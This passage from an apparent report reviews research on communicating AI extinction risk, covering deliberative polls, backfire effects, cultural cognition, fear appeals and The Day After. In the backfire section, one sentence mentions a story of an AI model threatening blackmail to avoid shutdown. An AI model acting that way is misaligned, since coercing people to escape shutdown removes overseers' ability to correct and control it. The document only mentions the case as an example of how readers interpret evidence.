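Ordinary citizens have deliberated on many public questions through deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin of Stanford University. The organisers first survey a random sample of the public, then invite people from the sample to take part and send them a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. For a weekend or so, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in front of everyone. At the end, participants privately retake the survey. Nobody asks them to reach agreement, so pressure to conform should be weaker than on a jury.

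A citizens' panel or assembly also recruits by lottery and hears from experts, but its members usually write joint recommendations. These show what the group could agree to, but they can hide it if, say, a third of the members never changed their minds. The private surveys of a deliberative poll are more useful for measuring changes of mind.

Good deliberative polls also survey a control group. In 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend. The organisers surveyed them and the control group again about a year later and found that the two groups' voting still differed. The event covered subjects like immigration and health care, which most voters had already heard plenty about.

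In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta used the method with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who deliberated about how AI chatbots should behave. Such a forum can show that laypeople are able to discuss AI sensibly after a briefing, but not what they would conclude about extinction.

Extinction would be a harder subject for the method, mainly because of the briefing. On immigration, advocates can usually agree on a set of facts and on the two or three main proposals. On AI, the organisers would have to decide whether a balanced panel has one speaker who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25%, or whether it should reflect the surveys of AI researchers, and participants might simply settle somewhere between the speakers. It would help to give citizens the 2023 forecasters' summaries of each side's best arguments, which the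 other side could largely reproduce. Organisers could also ask citizens at the end to write out the case they found less convincing, since a change in their estimates would not show whether they had understood it.

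## Backfire and identity: when evidence seems to push people apart

The forecasters who argued about AI for weeks mostly kept their views, but a warning could also make sceptical listeners more sceptical. Political scientists call it the backfire effect when evidence against a belief leads a person to hold that belief more strongly. If the effect were common, public warnings about AI would often strengthen the opposition to them. The idea became famous largely because of an experiment with 130 students.

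### The correction about Iraqi weapons

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2005 in which undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read an invented news story. In the story, President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by saying that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students also read a correction reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a programme to make them when American troops invaded. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed both, and that Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before the troops arrived.

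Among students who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it, while among conservatives agreement rose from 32% to 64%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read something unwelcome think up arguments against it, and can end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with. They ran three similar experiments with 197 people in spring 2006.

| Claim in the news story | Group inclined to believe it | What the correction did to that group |
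|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush had banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No clear change |

A fifth experiment, mentioned in a footnote, was about the war in Afghanistan and had no significant results relevant to the paper. So the corrections backfired in two of the five experiments.

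The Iraq result also rests on just 33 conservatives, and the two percentages imply that 11 or 14 of them read the correction. If the correction had no effect, we would expect about four of those students to agree with the statement, but seven of the 11, or nine of the 14, did. On the percentages alone, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Nyhan and Reifler's statistical model, which uses each student's place on a seven-point scale of ideology, gives stronger evidence, but from the same students. The tax result, with 60 conservatives, is harder to attribute to chance.

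It isn't clear why the Iraq correction worked on conservatives the second time. The 2006 version had a simpler statement to agree with, and by then the Bush administration was relying less on claims about weapons to justify the war, so conservatives may have had less to defend.

### Fifty-two attempts to find it again

Political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). In five experiments, more than 10,100 people read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. The statements covered 52 issues, chosen to include the polarised ones where backfire should be most likely. Wood and Porter found that none of the corrections backfired.

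People accepted some corrections more readily than others. According to *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections produced a statistically significant move towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues people did not clearly move, which is different from moving the wrong way. Wood and Porter told Poynter, a journalism institute, in 2016 that people were especially happy to accept a correction that let them contradict the other party.

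Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, count one backfire in 36 of Wood and Porter's tests. That makes backfire much rarer than many people concluded from the 2010 paper.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) agrees, calling backfire "extremely rare in practice". He complains that journalists had stretched his earlier paper into a claim that facts never change minds. He and Reifler had also worked with other researchers, including sceptics of the effect, to test a correction to a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported.

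Even so, 42% of Americans believed in 2015 that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs persist because corrections seldom reach the people who need them, lose their effect over time, and compete with politicians who keep repeating the false claim. Only 3% of Americans who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election also read the fact-check. When Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level.

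Nyhan also describes a kind of resistance in which people accept a fact but interpret it differently. They may agree that something bad happened, for instance, but blame someone else. Similarly, a reader could easily believe the story in Hou and colleagues' packet about an AI model that threatens blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but conclude that safety testing works because the testers caught the behavior.

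These studies used claims that researchers could check, so moving away from the correction was a mistake, but a person who lowers their estimate of AI catastrophe after hearing a warning is not necessarily making a mistake.

### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock drew a general rule from the failure to find backfire. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that facts and arguments move people a little in their direction, whichever group those people belong to. Republicans and Democrats may start far apart, but their responses look like two parallel lines on a graph. The typical effect of an article or a video advertisement is about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation.

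Coppock distinguishes a strong version of the rule, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak version, in which no group moves in the opposite direction from the information. He accepts that the strong version is sometimes false, but the weak version held in every experiment in his book.

In one of these studies, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%. A control group read nothing, and everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised the average rating by 1.13 points among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the gains were 0.52 and 0.29, respectively.

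Both parties moved towards Paul's position, as Coppock predicts, but probably not in parallel. In the online sample Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the standard errors suggest that the difference is real. The parties had begun a little over a point apart, so the article widened the gap between them by roughly half without making either party more hostile to a flat tax. Parallel movement would have left the gap unchanged. The absence of backfire is therefore little reason to expect that more information will bring the public to agree about AI.

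Guess and Coppock looked for backfire where earlier theories predicted it would be strongest. They surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control roughly ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage, and gave 683 people research summaries about the death penalty. In each study, they randomly assigned people to see information on one side or the other, or to a comparison condition. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction the information supported, although many were too small to distinguish from zero.

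Guess and Coppock adapted their death penalty study from a classic 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. In the original, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its view. When Guess and Coppock measured people's views directly and varied the evidence, supporters and opponents responded alike. In both groups, people who read two studies favouring deterrence scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two studies against it.

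An average can still hide a few people who move away from a message's position, because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the message. Guess and Coppock looked for indirect signs of such people in how widely the answers varied, since a message that pushes some readers toward its position and others away from it should spread the answers out. They found no extra spread in the gun control and death penalty studies. They did find it in one of the minimum wage groups, but it would also appear if some people were just easier to persuade than others.

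In the AI Impacts poll, too, some of the people who lowered their estimates may have been reacting against the argument they had read.

### How balanced information about nanotechnology divided its readers

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, is a better parallel to AI than Iraq or gun control. Americans already had settled opinions on those two issues, but nanotechnology was new to most of them in 2006. Polls at the time showed that people who knew more about it liked it more, and some researchers expected the wider public to warm to it as news spread.

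Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested that expectation on 1,862 Americans from a panel designed to represent the country. *Nature Nanotechnology* published a later version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible devices for spying on people. Everyone then said whether the risks would slightly or greatly outweigh the benefits, or the reverse.

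The researchers also measured each person's cultural outlook with 30 questions. "Hierarchs" are comfortable with authority and fixed social roles, and "egalitarians" are not. "Individualists" want society to leave people to look after themselves, while "communitarians" put the group first. Kahan and colleagues predicted that hierarchical individualists would see nanotechnology as safe, because they value industry and dislike restrictions on it. They expected egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust industry, to see it as dangerous. The table gives average answers on a four-point scale, where higher numbers mean more confidence that benefits outweigh risks.

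| Cultural outlook | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information had no effect on average, but hierarchical individualists who read it were more favourable than those who had not, and communitarians of both kinds were less favourable. An experimenter who looked only at the bottom row would have wrongly concluded that the information affected no one.

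These differences are small, since 0.16 is about a twentieth of the scale. If the 350 readers were split fairly evenly among the four types, chance would often shift a group of that size by 0.1, so no single row means much. The 0.32-point divergence between the top and bottom types is stronger evidence, but Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The theory also implies that hierarchical communitarians should have shared some of the hierarchs' confidence in industry, but they reacted just like the egalitarian communitarians.

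The experiment also explains why the polls had misled people. Americans who were already familiar with nanotechnology were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks (81%, against 47% of the rest). They were also less worried about nuclear power, private gun ownership and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. People who are relaxed about risk were probably also more inclined to read about new technology.

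### The same arguments from different experts

In the summer of 2007, Braman, Kahan and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether it matters who makes the argument. They showed about 800 Americans either a definition of nanotechnology alone or the definition with two opposing arguments, one for suspending development until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing it (*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, 2008). Individualists and communitarians moved apart again, but liberals and conservatives, who had moved apart in the first experiment, did not.

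Another 800 people read the same two arguments, each attributed to an invented policy expert from a major university and shown beside the expert's photograph and book list. One expert's list included *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another's included *People Before Profit!* Earlier tests had confirmed that people could guess the experts' values from such clues.

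When an egalitarian expert called for a halt to nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert defended its development, egalitarian and hierarchical readers moved further apart than when the arguments were unattributed. When the researchers swapped the experts' positions, egalitarian readers became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical readers. When experts of both outlooks were equally likely to argue either side, the division almost disappeared.

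The arguments stayed the same throughout. If people had been rejecting conclusions that offended their values, swapping the speakers should have made little difference. Braman and colleagues conclude that trust in people who share one's values matters more than dislike of an argument's conclusion.

That trust isn't obviously foolish, because whether risks outweigh benefits depends on how much one values privacy, industrial growth or a clean environment, as well as on facts about particles. Somebody with my values has probably weighed these things roughly as I would. This reason for trust is much weaker when the question is how likely human extinction is, because sharing my values doesn't make an expert better informed.

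Braman and colleagues deliberately compared separate groups because they thought people who have admitted to knowing little about a subject like to appear open-minded when researchers ask them again. This could hide people's tendency to divide in a pre/post design, which most of the AI studies used, including the AI Impacts poll and the Harvard lecture. Hoes and Gilardi's main experiments compared separate groups, so they would be better suited to detecting a cultural or partisan split.

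### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who led the nanotechnology work, thinks that people may judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them apart from their group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. Suppose a man fishes every weekend with friends who regard climate warnings as an excuse for regulation. Being wrong about the climate does him no harm, because his opinion doesn't affect the weather or policy. But if he starts repeating the warnings, he may lose some standing with his friends. This gives him a small incentive to find fault with the evidence, even if he isn't aware of it.

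The process happens only when people's answers to a factual question become a sign of which side they are on. Whether someone thinks antibiotics kill viruses, for example, doesn't signal a side. Once a question does, people examine unwelcome evidence closely and accept welcome evidence with less scrutiny. People who are good at examining evidence will find more faults in the unwelcome evidence, so the theory makes the surprising prediction that the best reasoners should disagree the most.

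Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, an experiment with 1,111 Americans. Some had to judge whether a skin cream worked from figures like these:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Many people see the large number in the first cell and decide that the cream works. But 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. People who were good with numbers got this right more often, whatever their politics.

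Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as results on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. With these labels, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and otherwise tended to stop at the tempting wrong answer. The gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate, as the theory predicted.

Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, following a plan they had published beforehand, and did not reproduce the widening gap.

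In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) describe a flaw in the usual design. Conservatives and liberals differ in both their loyalties and their existing beliefs about guns. Someone who has read for years that bans cut crime, and then sees figures that suggest the opposite, has a good reason to recheck the arithmetic even if they don't care about pleasing their friends. In three studies, the researchers measured and adjusted for these existing beliefs. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but its effect was no stronger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication seemed instead to strengthen the influence of existing beliefs.

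Druckman and McGrath (2019) raise a related objection in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*. Someone protecting an identity and someone who sincerely wants the truth but trusts different sources will often give identical answers in an experiment, and most studies cannot tell them apart. The second nanotechnology experiment comes closer than most because the researchers varied the sources, but its readers could have been either following people they believed or siding with their own camp.

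So identity does seem to influence how people judge evidence, but the claim that intelligence makes this worse is doubtful. That claim implies that teaching people more about AI would deepen any political division over it.

### How two reasonable people can move apart

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They read a warning from a safety researcher and a reassurance from an engineer at an AI company. Ana thinks the researcher would be twice as likely to give this warning if the danger were real than if it were not, but that an engineer whose salary depends on AI would say something reassuring almost regardless. Ben thinks the engineer knows the systems best, and that safety researchers nearly always give warnings. Each of them multiplies the starting odds by their own two likelihood ratios.

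| | Ratio for the warning | Ratio for the reassurance | Combined ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Ben | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 6.5% |

Ana and Ben started with the same estimate, read the same pages and followed the same rule, but Ana's estimate is now more than twice Ben's. Neither treated the warning as a reason to worry less or the reassurance as a reason to worry more.

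If Ana and Ben had read only the warning, Ana would have gone from 10% to 18% and Ben from 10% to 12%. This fits Coppock's pattern, in which people move in the direction of the argument but not equally far. The nanotechnology readers' responses are also compatible with that pattern. Those readers saw two opposing arguments at once, and people who weigh the arguments differently can move in opposite directions.

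Backfire is harder to explain by Bayesian updating. Ordinary distrust lowers the likelihood ratio to 1, so the message has no effect. Nyhan and Reifler similarly argued that conservatives who merely distrusted the media should have ignored the correction. For a message to backfire, the reader has to think the source would be more likely to say it if it were false than if it were true.

Some warnings about AI may seem more likely to be given when the danger isn't real. Suppose Ben hears the head of an AI company say that AI could end humanity, and he takes this as advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. He thinks a company head has a 40% chance of saying this if the technology is harmless, and a 30% chance if it is dangerous, because the company would then have something to hide. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so his estimate of the danger should fall from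 10% to about 8%. Few people are this cynical about most sources, which may be why researchers rarely find backfire.

This arithmetic can't show whether Ana and Ben are right to trust the people they trust. Ben may distrust safety researchers because he has followed their forecasts closely or because his friends make jokes about them, and Bayes' theorem applies the same way in both cases.

### Reassurance about genetically modified food

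Information can also affect what people do without changing what they think. Scholderer and Frewer (2003), in *The Biotechnology Communication Paradox*, tested several ways of informing consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom about genetically modified food, which many Europeans already distrusted. The information did not change participants' attitudes, but those who received any were less likely to choose genetically modified products than those who received none.

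Scholderer and Frewer attribute this to attitude activation. Shoppers who think little about genetic modification may pick a yoghurt on price or flavour. Reading about it, even in balanced or favourable terms, reminds them that they dislike it, and that dislike then affects their choice more. So a message can be counterproductive without changing people's opinions.

In this case, the reassuring message backfired, and those trying to calm the public should worry most about repeating the mistake. An AI company that explains how carefully it guards against catastrophe may mainly remind its customers that catastrophe is possible. Warnings might likewise make people who already find talk of extinction absurd quicker to dismiss any proposal connected with it. Measuring beliefs alone would miss both effects, so researchers would also need to observe a choice, such as whether people sign a petition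 or buy a product.

### Who is speaking when the subject is AI

Coppock's rule excludes a large class of messages called group cues, which tell people which groups support a position without giving any reason to agree with it. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually become more favourable to it and Democratic voters less favourable. This is recoil in the full sense, since Democrats move away from the bill because of who supports it. The evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for backfire against facts.

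In practice, arguments and cues arrive together. The flat tax article Coppock used identified its author as a Republican from Kentucky, which may partly explain why Republicans moved further. Warnings about AI also come with a source, such as a scientist who left Google, a billionaire with known politics, a senator, or a campaigner.

No published experiment appears to have held an argument about AI extinction constant while varying the party or cultural outlook of the person making it. The studies described so far compared arguments, topics and wordings. The Existential Risk Observatory did use clips about figures as different as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, but the content changed with the speaker, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The speaker may matter, since in message tests people on the left and the right respond differently to warnings from the heads of AI companies.

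Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by adapting Braman and colleagues' design. They could attribute an argument about losing control of AI to invented experts with recognisably different politics, attribute an opposing argument to other invented experts, and compare all the pairings with a group that reads both arguments unsigned. They should ask participants for the probability of losing control as well as their opinion on regulation, since party cues may affect what people want governments to do more than what they expect to happen.

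The nanotechnology results may overstate what such an experiment would find. In 2006, 53% of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology, so they had little else to go on besides a book list and a photograph. Most people have now formed some impression of AI from using it. But party leaders and commentators have had several years to take sides on AI, and a real politician is a much stronger cue than an invented professor.

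Current evidence suggests that arguments about AI risk are unlikely to make a sceptical audience more sceptical. Studies covering dozens of political issues have almost never found this effect across a whole group, and the closest case in the AI studies is a 4-point fall among ten self-described experts at Harvard. It is more plausible that an audience would divide after hearing both sides, but the nanotechnology experiments found only small shifts, which could reflect different levels of trust rather than hostility to evidence. The danger that deserves most attention is that worry about AI becomes associated with one party or cultural group. If the ideological gap keeps widening, as recent polls suggest, the more likely causes are political leaders' statements and the different sources each side believes, and better arguments would do little to change either.

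## Frightening messages and repeated warnings

A warning can also fail because it frightens people so much that they stop listening, or because they have heard it too many times. Commentators worried about frightening people too much in November 1983, shortly before the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack and its aftermath in Kansas and Missouri.

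About 100 million people watched the television film *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, as Overpeck (2012) reports in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, who wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties, hoping to gain recruits. Conservative commentators predicted hysteria. Psychiatric associations warned of side effects, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency increased its staffing, according to Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) in *War of the Worlds Revisited*. However, the hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls.

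### What the film changed

Weeks of publicity gave researchers time to question people before and after the broadcast. The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the many resulting studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). The table gives her main conclusions.

| Subject | After the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | More frequent, among non-viewers too, but fading after several weeks |
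| Expected conditions after a nuclear war | More pessimism about shelter, food, medical care and one's own survival |
| Fear, worry and hopelessness | Higher in some studies, for at least two weeks |
| Likelihood of a nuclear war | No change |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No change |
| Sense that one's political actions matter | No change |
| Contact with anti-nuclear groups | More, mostly to ask for information |

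The film therefore mainly affected salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns. Fiske credits the publicity more than the film itself, since people who hadn't watched also thought more about nuclear war. In a study she includes, Feldman and Sigelman found that worry and thinking about the subject rose most among less-educated viewers.

The most consistent result was no change in policy views, for which Fiske cites 14 papers. For one of them, *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984), interviewers telephoned 510 people across the country on the evening of the broadcast before it began, and 418 after it ended. Support for a nuclear freeze did not change. A survey that size would miss a change of five percentage points more than half the time, and Coppock estimates that a typical article or advertisement shifts views by five points. Fourteen papers that found no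 effect are stronger evidence, though they don't rule out a shift of a point or two.

A larger effect was perhaps unlikely, since about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze and the film did not discuss policy. Overpeck describes two politically active families who watched it for a television programme. Both thought it argued against nuclear deterrence, and neither changed its opinion of that argument.

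Adams did find one surprising change. Before the film, 47% of people declined to name either President Reagan or Walter Mondale, his Democratic rival, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58% declined. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in a thousand surveys. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, a later account of the same survey, call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Reagan's secretary of state may have contributed to it by appearing on ABC straight after the film to say that American policy was meant to prevent such a war. People who answer the telephone late on a Sunday evening may also differ from those who answer earlier.

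### Did it make people feel helpless?

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disagree with the finding that people's sense of their own power did not change. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, people had less faith that their own actions could help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive one.

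Schofield and Pavelchak questioned the same people twice, which may be why they saw a fall that Adams missed. But they found many of the changes among people who had not watched, so the film alone can't explain them. The survey had no group that escaped the publicity, so other causes, such as events in the news, remain possible.

The same people, especially the viewers, were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war. Evidently, people can become more inclined to try to prevent a disaster even as they feel less able to. But these were intentions, and Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to Congress or the White House, though Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls.

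By Bayesian standards, the audience seems to have reacted fairly sensibly. A television network could make a drama about nuclear war whether or not a war was likely, so the film was barely evidence about the probability of war. Most studies found that viewers' estimates of that probability did not change, though Schofield and Pavelchak report an effect. The film did contain information about what would follow an attack, and viewers' expectations about that changed. A film about an AI catastrophe would be equally weak evidence that one is coming, and viewers who raised their estimates after seeing it would be responding to its vividness.

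### How quickly the fear passed

Daniel and colleagues measured the mood of 37 people before and after the film. On a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, the average rose from 41 to 55. Depression and hostility rose too. One participant wrote "drained" on the form and dropped out.

The researchers asked everyone to fill in the questionnaires again at home 72 hours later, but only 19 did. Their scores had risen from 44 to 56 during the film and were back down to 42. This recovery is uncertain because people who were still upset, or people who had forgotten the film, may have been less willing to reply. The volunteers were also unusual, as many came to a screening at a Unitarian church and 13 were active in groups concerned with nuclear war.

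The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which a film about accidents in a woodworking shop raised men's anxiety by 14 points. *The Day After* raised it by 11. Daniel and colleagues suggest that a workshop accident may have seemed more relevant to everyday life, or that people defend themselves more strongly against the thought of losing the whole world. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that the scale of a catastrophe determines how frightening it is.

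Children, about whom adults had worried most, were also not very upset by the film overall, according to *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast. Older children were more upset than younger ones.

### Threats with and without a remedy

One psychological theory predicted a worse result. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defences against alarming messages that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in the 1950s: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the person delivering the message, or avoid and play down the subject.

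Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain when this happens. According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended remedy works ("response efficacy") and whether they could carry it out ("self-efficacy"). If they believe both, they deal with the danger ("danger control"). Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or rejecting the message ("fear control").

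A warning about tetanus fits the first case well, because the vaccine works and anyone can ask a doctor for it. *The Day After* looks like the second. It closed with a hope that nations and their leaders would find a way to avert nuclear war, which gave viewers nothing to do. Steyaert (1985) therefore predicted in *When Imagination Defies Television* that viewers would be less inclined to work against nuclear war after seeing it. But in a survey of 63 students before and after the film, viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who had not seen it became more favourable to nuclear warfare. Schofield and Pavelchak's finding that intentions to act rose also seems to conflict with the prediction.

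Fiske's description of people who did act supports the theory better. Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war often, and believed that citizens working together could prevent it but that nobody could survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, expected a war they could survive but not prevent. Both groups had found a response they thought would work. Most people were neither activists nor survivalists, although respondents to local surveys put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at between a third and a half on average, and most people did not expect to survive one.

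Worrying about a danger and despairing over it may also be separate reactions. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes a study of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984 in which frequent worry about nuclear war was unrelated to the belief that humanity would probably not survive. Students who worried often were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who despaired were less interested and felt more alienated. These are only correlations, and alienated teenagers may be quicker to expect the end of the world, but the findings suggest that a survey of AI attitudes should ask about worry and hopelessness separately.

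### What experiments on fear have found

Most experiments on frightening messages concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who saw a frightening message was therefore closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups.

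Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that a frightening message should also reassure people about the remedy. The strong version is that the message will backfire without this reassurance, and the weak version is that it will just work less well. The data supported only the weak version. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

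Their results also bear on a common argument against extinction messages, that people turn away from talk of their own death. Of the 248 samples, 89 received messages that mentioned death. The results supported none of the tested predictions about when mentioning death would help or hurt.

Fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended something people had to keep doing. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants to warn people about AI, because political campaigning nearly always requires repeated action.

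Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people that a frightening message influenced intentions and behaviour more if it also said that the remedy works. Telling people they were capable of carrying it out made no difference. Messages that described the remedy as ineffective were not significantly less influential than messages that didn't mention whether it works.

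That last result provides little evidence about whether warnings are safe when the threat has no remedy. The messages left out the remedy, but they warned about problems whose remedies people mostly knew already. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung does not need the caption to explain that it is possible to stop smoking.

The difference between what a message says and what people believe after reading it may also explain why specialists still disagree. An encyclopaedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), concludes that fear appeals work only when perceived efficacy is high, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average benefit even without statements about efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier analysis of attempts to make people more aware of risks. Attempts that strengthened people's belief both that the remedy works and that they could carry it out had an effect of 0.98 standard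 deviations, compared with 0.38 for those that strengthened only belief in the remedy. The first figure rests on seven comparisons and the second on eight, so neither is precise. Still, a sentence like "you can do this" may fail to help because few people believe it.

The experiments don't rule out avoidance either. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that people reacted most defensively when a message was very frightening but gave them little reason to think they could do anything about the danger. This is consistent with the later findings, because someone can be defensive and still give a slightly more worried answer on a questionnaire. Participants in an experiment have also agreed to read the whole message, but people at home can stop, as some viewers of *The Day After* did during the attack scenes.

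Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. A review of 54 studies, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

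Climate change resembles AI catastrophe more than tetanus does, because no individual can prevent it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of influencing people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message meant to arouse negative emotions about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also let participants do a tedious task to have real trees planted.

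Doom-and-gloom messages about climate change increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. They also reduced tree planting, as did several other approaches, and no approach increased it. The best approaches for the remaining outcomes had small effects. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%.

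Fear control does not explain the drop in tree planting well, because sharing rose, and people trying to put a frightening subject out of their minds would presumably not want to post about it. Some approaches that did not rely on fear also reduced tree planting, so the extra minutes of reading and writing may just have used up participants' patience. Planting trees also took more work than sharing, which takes a click. Similarly, in 1983 people rang anti-nuclear groups for information, but few went further.

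If researchers had asked only about sharing, they would have concluded that the frightening message worked. The AI experiments described so far mainly measured what people said, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

### Four explanations that people call fatigue

Public concern about a danger can fall for at least four reasons, which call for different responses. When this happens, campaigners often say that the public has grown tired of the warning.

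| Explanation | Why concern or attention falls | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Message fatigue | People are bored or irritated by hearing the same thing | They avoid the message but may still believe it |
| False alarms | Earlier warnings did not come true | They trust the source less, even if they seldom hear from it |
| Finite pool of worry | Another problem has taken its place | Concern falls as a rival worry rises |
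| Declining news attention | Journalists have moved on | Concern returns when coverage does |

**Declining news attention** is the explanation with the clearest support in the nuclear case. People thought about nuclear war more while the newspapers were full of *The Day After*, whether or not they had watched it, but this stopped after several weeks. Feldman and Sigelman found that the increase was among people who read about the film or discussed it. Yet support for a nuclear freeze had been high for decades. People stopped thinking about the subject without changing their opinions, which is why polls can show sharp rises and falls in how much people think about a risk while their estimates of its size hardly move.

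**The finite pool of worry** is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new concern pushes out an old one. The pandemic was a good test of this. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished. Likewise, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study did not generally become less concerned about AI's present harms after reading about extinction risks.

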